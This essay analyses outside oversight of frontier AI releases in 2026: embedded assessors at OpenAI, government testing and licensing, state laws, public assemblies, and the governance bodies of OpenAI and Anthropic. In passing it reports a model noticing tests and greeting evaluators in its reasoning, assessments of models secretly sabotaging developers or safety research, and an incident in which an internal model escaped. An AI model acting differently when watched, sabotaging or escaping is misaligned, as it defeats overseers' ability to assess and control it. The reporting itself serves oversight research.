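Until the autumn of 2026, outside assessors mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its launch. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive people or sabotage their work, had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it a version without the usual guardrails, but its own communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. METR disclosed this requirement in the post, so readers can take it into account, but they can't see what it changed.

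A short test can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. An assessor who runs 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the assessor could search the records of a million tasks the model had done inside the company, there would be about 100 cases to find.

Apollo points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version also comes too late for dangers that arise earlier, such as the Hugging Face incident. Models have also become better at recognising tests. Argon, another model Apollo examined, often mentioned that it might be in a test, and when asked about this, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo found that Argon misbehaved less than its predecessors, but was less confident in that result because these mentions were so frequent.

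### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Embedded assessors work inside a company and use some of its internal systems, so they can look for problems while a model is still in training. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such assessors, and on 12 September Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to take disputes to someone more senior.

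OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that post, the assessors' own announcements and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
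| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise in training runs | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

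These are good subjects to start with, since the Hugging Face attack began in internal use. But none of the four is assigned to judge whether a particular model is ready for release. An assessment may also finish after OpenAI has moved on to a newer model. Apollo's will last until about March 2027, and OpenAI moved from Astra to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in less than eleven weeks.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. If Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. OpenAI told NPR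 that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. Both judgements are fair. OpenAI has let credible critics see material that outsiders rarely see, and it could still keep the pledge by widening their access in 2027.

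#### Publication

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI will read it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. This is a serious gap, because an internal-only model caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

Apollo has a similar agreement, under which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours about OpenAI from being published, but it also lets the company block a true statement that Apollo can't otherwise prove by declining to confirm it.

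Both organisations can tell readers how restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo has said publicly that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. If Apollo reports in March that it found no sabotage, readers will need to know whether it examined everything it wanted to.

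OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it needs a deadline. Otherwise, a company could keep postponing bad news by leaving the problem unfixed.

#### Disputes and conflicts of interest

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company and then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the SSC directly, and will give it the unredacted report. This is probably the most valuable part of the agreement, because the SSC, unlike Transluce, can halt a release.

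OpenAI's rules for the programme require disclosure of conflicts of interest and set cooling-off periods, which usually prevent people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, which is a reasonable view given that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. The work may make models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence.

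An unpaid assessor can still depend on a company's goodwill. Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much Transluce sees. Financial auditors have faced a stronger version of this problem. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing a lot of money if it objected to Enron's accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of each company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

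OpenAI could follow that example by letting the SSC choose the assessors and guarantee their access for two years. Only the SSC could end an assessment early, and it would have to publish its reasons. The SSC could also promise not to approve a release until any assessor's warning of severe harm had been answered. Assessors could then delay a launch but not block it permanently, which seems about right because they are unelected and can be wrong.

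### The October dismissals

Assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers (Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni) for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

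OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 9 October).

The researchers gave a very different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had itself brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three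 for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled. Both could be partly true. A person whose job is to talk to an assessor can still share something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors, as the researchers said they feared. Drawing on his experience of helping AI whistleblowers, Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the episode shows the risk of self-policing. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't mention private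 assessors such as METR.

OpenAI could make employees less afraid to talk to assessors by giving them a written list of what they may share. An independent lawyer who reports to the Safety and Security Committee could also review any dismissal that involves contact with an assessor, and publish a conclusion without revealing confidential information.

### Government testing

Government testers don't need a company's business, which makes them more independent than most private assessors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested several companies' models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use.

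On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published outside evidence on OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), both models attacked a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. They took over the network without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models.

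The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Still, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is striking, and the testers who found it have no stake in OpenAI's sales.

The test doesn't show that OpenAI was right to release Astra. The institute switched off the safeguards to measure what the models could do, so its results provide little evidence of whether those safeguards would stop a criminal. The results also appeared 89 days after Astra's release. The institute can't legally block a launch, and it relies on companies for early access, which they could withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

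### American licensing in practice

The United States government has more power over releases, much of it acquired without a licensing law. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

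On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. This seems right, because a company that has seen a rival forced to withdraw two models is unlikely to treat the next request as optional.

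This is the only outside check in 2026 that clearly stopped people from using a leading model. It may have been justified, but the public can't judge that without knowing what standard the models failed to meet and what changed by 1 July. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

An official who stops a release may also have motives other than safety. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to more organisations while the National Security Agency was using it, so the government was judging wider access to a model it used itself. A shortage of independent expertise also weakens outside checks. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, the computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez argued in June that nearly everybody who understands the most advanced systems works for the companies that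 build them. Policymakers therefore depend for advice on the businesses they want to regulate. Asawa and Gonzalez would like governments, industry and philanthropists to permanently fund public-interest institutions with enough computing power and skilled staff to study these systems themselves.

They also compare AI with medicine, where a company develops a drug but doesn't decide alone whether it is fit for sale. American drug regulators apply a standard written in law, work to target dates and publish their reviews of the drugs they approve. An AI licensing system could do the same while keeping the details of dangerous tests secret. The European Union has moved in this direction. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, demand that a company restrict or withdraw one, and fine a company that refuses.

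### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, including ordinary chatbots. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

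These commitments have dates and name the companies responsible, so anyone will be able to check in January whether each company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to judge how good the auditors are. The companies have to hire them a month before the standards are due, so at first an auditor may only be able to measure a company against that company's own rules. The Accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline risks displeasing the government but won't be fined.

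OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfil commitments it made under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. He also notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. Unless somebody keeps a record of both promises, a weaker one to the government can replace a stronger one to the public.

### Three state laws

Three states have passed laws with penalties, all of which apply mainly to large developers of the most advanced models. In California and New York, "large" means annual revenue above $500 million.

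| Law | When it applies | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties to the other two, and an independent audit every year |

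Companies will probably follow New York's shorter deadline everywhere, since a company that has reported an incident to New York on the third day gains little by waiting until the fifteenth to tell California. California requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that only exposes a company's data might not qualify.

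The three laws make companies write down their own rules and penalise companies that break them, but none requires a state's permission before a release. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left out the ban. Penalising companies for breaking their own rules is an improvement on a voluntary framework, but it gives them a reason to write vague ones. A company that promises to "consider" outside advice is much less likely to break the law than one that promises to follow it.

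The fines are also small. New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Delaying a major launch by a month could easily cost more than that, and companies may worry more about the publicity than the fine.

Illinois's audits could make the biggest difference, because an independent auditor would examine every large developer each year, invited or not. But they are a poor fit for individual releases. Companies now release several models a year, so an annual auditor will often review a release decision months after the company made it. The first audits will come more than a year after Astra's launch. If an auditor finds in 2028 that a company skipped a test, the finding may be valuable in helping to prevent the next mistake, but it will come too late for the model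 already on sale.

### Whom does a government represent?

Sceptics can object that a state or national government doesn't represent humanity any more than a company does. Illinois's legislators answer to roughly one in 650 of the world's people. People in Lagos or Jakarta can't vote against an official in Washington who takes a model off the market or allows the release of a dangerous one.

A government at least answers to voters, who can remove it, whereas OpenAI's users can't remove Altman. Courts can also overrule officials who exceed their powers. But voters' control depends on knowing what their government did. While the American framework remains secret, they can't tell whether officials protected them from a dangerous model or did a favour to a competitor.

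Answering to voters is a better reason to let a government prevent a catastrophe than to let it choose which foreigners get a helpful tool. An American official who stops a model that could help someone start an epidemic protects Nigerians as well as Americans, because the disease would cross borders. American and foreign interests diverge when a model is useful and in short supply. British banks wanted Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, and no American official would lose an election for making them wait.

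If every government could veto a release worldwide, the world would lose many good models. If ten governments each reviewed a safe and useful model, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking it, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would block it. It would be better to share test results with many governments and let each decide for its own territory. A worldwide halt should require agreement among several of them, except in an emergency.

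### Asking the public

Companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most popular statements into a set of principles, trained a model on them and compared it with one trained on principles that Anthropic had written. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The public's model was less biased on a standard test and performed about as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later used one idea from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, in its commercial models.

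Later in 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, discussed chatbots in small online groups and put questions to experts. They answered the same survey before and after, so the organisers could see how discussion affected their views. OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers from a model, and used the results to revise parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

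None of these experiments had binding power over a release decision. Participants considered how a chatbot should behave, not whether a company should launch it, and they didn't see confidential test results. The companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. An experiment like this can improve a product, but it can also let a company present something it already wanted to do as a democratic choice.

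A release decision involves questions that technical knowledge can't answer, such as how many people a company may expose to fraud so that others get a better assistant. Engineers have no more authority on that question than other members of the public, though companies can reasonably object that most people know too little about hacking or biology to judge a safety test. Ireland has shown that ordinary people can handle difficult questions if they have time and advice. In 2017, its Citizens' Assembly of 99 members of the public and a judge as chair recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the following year. The assembly had influence because parliament had committed to responding to its recommendations.

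An AI company could make a similar commitment. Once a year, before any particular model is waiting for approval, it could ask an assembly of people from many countries to decide which harms the company may accept in exchange for which benefits. The assembly would need independent organisers, a summary of the test results and the power to choose some of its own questions. To release a model against the assembly's advice, the company would have to publish its reasons and wait 30 days.

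Random selection alone would not protect small groups. If 1% of the population would bear most of the harm from a release, an assembly of 100 people chosen at random would have a 37% chance of including none of them. The organisers should reserve seats for the people the release is most likely to harm, which means someone has to estimate who they are before the assembly meets.

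## Boards and trustees charged with the mission

A board can give a company orders from the inside, while assessors can warn it and governments can threaten it. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body whose job is to protect the company's mission, and five things determine whether it can.

A board charged with the mission needs a duty to it that outranks stockholders' financial interests, because directors who only have to balance the two can nearly always defend the more profitable choice. It needs information that doesn't all pass through the chief executive, and staff who can make sense of it. Its members need enough independence to say no without risking their own wealth or careers. Finally, the board needs a power short of dismissal, because a board that can only fire the chief executive will rarely act, and may wreck the company when it does. If it can hold back a model for three weeks,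 for example, it can act often and its mistakes will do much less damage.

### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. On paper the board was very strong, because it controlled the for-profit subsidiary outright, owed its duty to the mission and didn't answer to investors. Four of its six members voted for the dismissal, and three of those four had no job at OpenAI.

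Altman's dismissal lasted four days. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left.

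People still disagree about why the board failed. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. It found in 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman respond.

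Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board couldn't get reliable information. She said it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She believed the directors had to act in secret because Altman would have tried to stop them.

Fortune (2026) blames the structure and reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal. It compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent board could damage its owner, Unilever, without suffering any of the harm. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that such directors "could do whatever they wanted" and that nobody could easily remove them.

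Fried's criticism applies better to Ben & Jerry's than to OpenAI, where the directors lost within a week. OpenAI's directors had plenty of legal power, but the company's value lay mostly in people who could quit. The other two explanations fit together. A board without its own staff or reliable information couldn't prepare a convincing case, and employees had little cause to take the board's side because it gave them almost no reasons.

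If WilmerHale was right about the motive, the episode didn't test what employees would do if a board stopped a dangerous model. Some employees had joined OpenAI because they worried about such models and might well have backed the directors. A commenter in the online discussion *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* distinguishes governance that is "ineffective by design" from governance that is ineffective in practice. OpenAI's old board was ineffective in practice, which is more worrying because nobody can spot the problem by reading the certificate.

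### What the attorneys general secured

The October 2025 restructuring gave the OpenAI Foundation less control over the business than the old nonprofit had, but its powers are more specific. The table combines the terms signed by the California Attorney General (2025) and details from Not For Private Gain about the company's certificate.

| Subject | What the Foundation or its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can do | Limits |
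|---|---|---|
| Directors | Appoint every director of the for-profit company and remove any of them | Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months |
| The company's basic rules | Refuse to let it change its mission or governance guidelines, sell major assets or create most new kinds of voting stock | The Foundation's own board can give up the special shares that carry these rights |
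| Safety and security | Approve or reject the company's actions | OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines this right |
| Releases | Require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the company's risk thresholds | The Foundation must warn the attorney general before it materially changes this power |
| Information | The SSC's chair can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives what its directors receive | The agreement gives this right to the chair only |
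| Staff and technology | Use the company's employees, research and models without charge | The request must be reasonable, but the Foundation's board has the last word in a dispute |

The power over releases is the most useful because it is a limited power of a kind the old board never developed. The SSC can delay a launch without proving that OpenAI broke its safety framework or threatening anyone's job, and a three-week delay would be unlikely to make 700 people resign.

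Under the new structure, the Foundation has no special rights over AGI, which is an important loss. OpenAI had once promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built, and its agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI. The Foundation can appoint and remove directors and object on safety or security grounds, but it can't decide that a safe AGI should not become a commercial product.

### What the mission-only rule leaves out

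On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests and "any other interest" besides the mission. The rule covers only those issues, so most decisions about access and payment fall outside it. OpenAI's directors can consider stockholders' profits when they decide how much to charge for a subscription, where to sell it and how much to give away. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not covering lobbying either, since a company's profits and its mission can easily conflict when it asks lawmakers for weaker regulation.

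Some decisions involve both security and business. Deciding who may use a model trained for hacking is clearly a security issue. Deciding what to charge for it also affects security, though it looks like ordinary business, because a price that a small town's water company can't afford leaves its systems just as exposed as a refusal would. The directors have to ignore the lost revenue if the price counts as a security issue, but otherwise they can charge as much as large customers will pay.

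Outsiders can't tell where OpenAI draws this line. The memorandum applies the rule to everything the SSC's members do in that role, so the committee might be able to extend the rule by taking up a new subject. But a September 2024 resolution limits the committee's work, and OpenAI has published neither that resolution nor the contract containing the approval right. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing both, with sensitive technical details removed.

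Even when the rule clearly applies, directors don't have to choose the safest option, because the mission they must serve includes the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. Suppose a two-month delay would cost OpenAI $3 billion in sales. The rule bars a director from counting that as a loss to stockholders. But she could still count it as a loss to the mission, by arguing that the $3 billion would have bought the computing power OpenAI needs to stay ahead of a careless rival, and that falling behind would be bad for humanity.

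Directors who make that argument may be sincere and are sometimes correct, so banning it would be a mistake. A better safeguard would be to require any director who makes it to put it in writing, with figures, before the vote. The SSC could then check whether the company needed the money for the mission or would have spent it on something else.

### The committee's first year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no resistance.

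This is encouraging, and a much better record than the old board's, but it is hard to interpret. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee asked for the delays. Kolter had chaired it since September 2024, so both requests might predate the restructuring. Executives may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it hasn't yet asked for anything they strongly opposed. Two delays would also suggest a much more demanding committee if it had done five reviews than if it had done fifty.

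In late September 2026, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that the company's researchers had raised. The decision was costly, coming less than a month after the first Astra model went on sale. But it is a limited test of a committee, which matters most when researchers and executives disagree, because the company acted on its researchers' concerns.

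Much less is known about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes that made the attack foreseeable. The right to information belongs to the chair and covers what the company's directors receive, so a warning that never reaches them may never reach him. The committee could close this gap by requiring the security team to report every serious alert directly to the committee within a day.

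#### Two boards with the same members

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board, so the others, including Altman, had to oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The overlap weakens the Foundation's power to remove directors more than its other powers. Suppose the Foundation's board has eleven members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. A majority is six, so the two independent members would have to persuade at least four of the others to dismiss someone who serves with them on the company's board.

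In July OpenAI added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run large financial companies. Both companies are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI features them on its website. The agreements require a majority of the for-profit company's directors to be independent, but they let that board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily meets a narrow definition of independence. Not For Private Gain says most of the directors are too entangled with OpenAI's business or its industry for that to mean much. A customer's chief executive can still be an effective director, and may be quick to object to an unreliable product, but he also wants the next model early and at a good price.

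The appointment of Paul Christiano in September was an improvement. He researches AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and led OpenAI's work on it until 2021. The OpenAI Foundation put him on its board and on the SSC, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He and Kolter are the two separate directors that the agreements required the Foundation to have by late October 2026.

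Christiano seems unlikely to tell executives only what they want to hear. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will now stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. That avoids an obvious conflict of interest but deprives the government of some expertise it badly needs.

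Two directors who serve only the Foundation may still not be enough to win a vote on the SSC. The committee had four members, including Kolter, when OpenAI reorganised it in September 2024. If the other three, who also sit on the company's board, are still serving, Kolter and Christiano hold two of five seats. The attorneys general could have required a majority of the committee to serve only the Foundation. OpenAI could make that change itself with one more appointment.

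#### Who does the committee's work

The SSC's members are part-time directors. If a member gives the committee 200 hours a year and it reviews 20 releases, that leaves ten hours for each release and none for incidents, training runs or the company's security. Without staff of their own, the members depend on summaries from employees who work for the executives whose decisions the committee is reviewing.

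Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation hadn't appointed a chief executive either. It may have oversight staff whom OpenAI hasn't mentioned, but critics have asked about this repeatedly, and OpenAI could easily answer them.

The agreements let the Foundation borrow the company's employees free of charge, so it can't blame the company for a shortage of people. But borrowed employees would be of limited use because they would eventually return to the managers they had been checking. The Foundation could hire its own engineers instead. Twenty at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 0.01% of its wealth. They should receive no OpenAI stock and should report to Kolter.

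Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 terms and could confirm that OpenAI was complying with five. It presumed compliance with eight more because it saw no sign of a breach, and it listed three as possible breaches: the mission-only rule, the Foundation's resources and the independence of directors. The group opposed the restructuring, so OpenAI would probably rate its own compliance higher. But even a sympathetic reader would have to presume a lot, because the relevant contracts, meetings and policies are private.

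### Anthropic's seven seats

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) exercises its power through the board of directors, and that power has grown in stages. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board now has seven seats.

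Anthropic says in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, that the trust "generally" elects and removes a majority of the directors. Stokel-Walker counts four seats for the trust on that basis. Ortutay explains an important exception covered by the word "generally". The trust elects three directors by itself, and other stockholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Ortutay expects the founders to control that committee.

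The founders will also choose the three directors whom stockholders elect. The seven of them own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the share keeps that weight even if the founders give away nearly all their other stock. Four founders who agree can use its votes to fill all three seats, but if no majority agrees, the votes follow those of the public stockholders.

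The table shows how some disputes would probably end if the board decides by simple majority and the directors vote with whoever elected them.

| Dispute | Result |
|---|---|
| The trust's three directors and the seventh want to delay a release | They win by 4 to 3 |
| The seventh director sides with the founders' three | The founders' side wins by 4 to 3 |
| The seventh seat is empty and the board splits 3 to 3 | The chief executive decides, if a rule in force before the listing still applies |
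| The trust wants to replace one of its own three directors | The trust can do so alone |
| The trust wants to replace the seventh director | It needs the nominating committee's consent |
| Stockholders vote on a general proposal | The founders win if at least four of them agree |

The trust therefore can't guarantee itself a majority, but it can prevail if the seventh director agrees with it or one of the founders' directors changes sides. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the board would have to go through the effort of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority".

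The nominating committee owes its power to an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board nominees, but exempts a company if one holder controls its board elections. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and is using the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. Anthropic thus relies on the trust's control of the board to justify an arrangement that makes that control incomplete.

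The trust was also slow to use the power it had. Before the listing, it could elect four of the seven directors without this exception. But one of those four seats became vacant when Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and it was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). For about five months the trust had three directors instead of a majority, and under the rules then in force Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have broken a tie. Finding a good director takes time, particularly one without conflicts of interest, but this was the trustees' clearest chance to hold a majority, just before the founders gained a say over the deciding seat.

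### What the trustees can do between elections

Electing directors is a slow way for the trust to influence a release. The trust's members have a purer duty to the mission than the directors do, but the directors cast the board's votes and don't take orders from the trust. A director has to balance interests like any director of a public benefit corporation and, unlike OpenAI's directors, has no duty to disregard stockholders' financial interests on safety questions.

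The trustees have a few more direct powers. They receive advance notice of some major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They must also approve the risk report if Anthropic relies heavily on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead. But Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Under Anthropic's safety framework, two executives normally make that decision.

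Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk. In late October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan brings useful knowledge of how regulators decide whether a dangerous product is safe enough to sell. Neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee needs technical staff as much as OpenAI's does.

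The trustees are more financially independent than most directors. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, whereas many of the people they oversee will become richer if a launch goes ahead. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their own successors. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

In October 2026 Anthropic's trust had one empty seat and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair. Christiano, one of the first trustees and the best-known alignment researcher to have served on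 the trust, left in 2024 and now helps to oversee OpenAI. The trust could use its empty seat to replace his expertise.

Outsiders can't tell how well informed the trustees are or what staff they have. The trust doesn't have to make public filings. In October, loops noted that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can elect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also calls the trust opaque.

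Anthropic could let the three directors whom the trust elects delay a release by 30 days if all three agree, up to twice a year. This would help more than adding another director. The three wouldn't need the seventh director's vote, and the company would lose at most 60 days a year. The founders could still release the model after the delay, but they would know that every director the trust had chosen by itself thought it was too early.

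### Who can overrule the trust

From the beginning, Anthropic's plan allowed very large majorities of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the trust an experiment, and this power makes sense if trustees prove incompetent or fall under somebody's influence. The listing changed who can use the power. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their special share and can overrule the trust together with the employees.

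Anthropic employees other than the founders will receive their own class of stock, which has no economic value and votes only on certain limited matters. In 2023 OpenAI's employees overruled their board by threatening to resign, a power they had by accident. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has made a similar power formal, and its employees could help overrule the trustees by voting.

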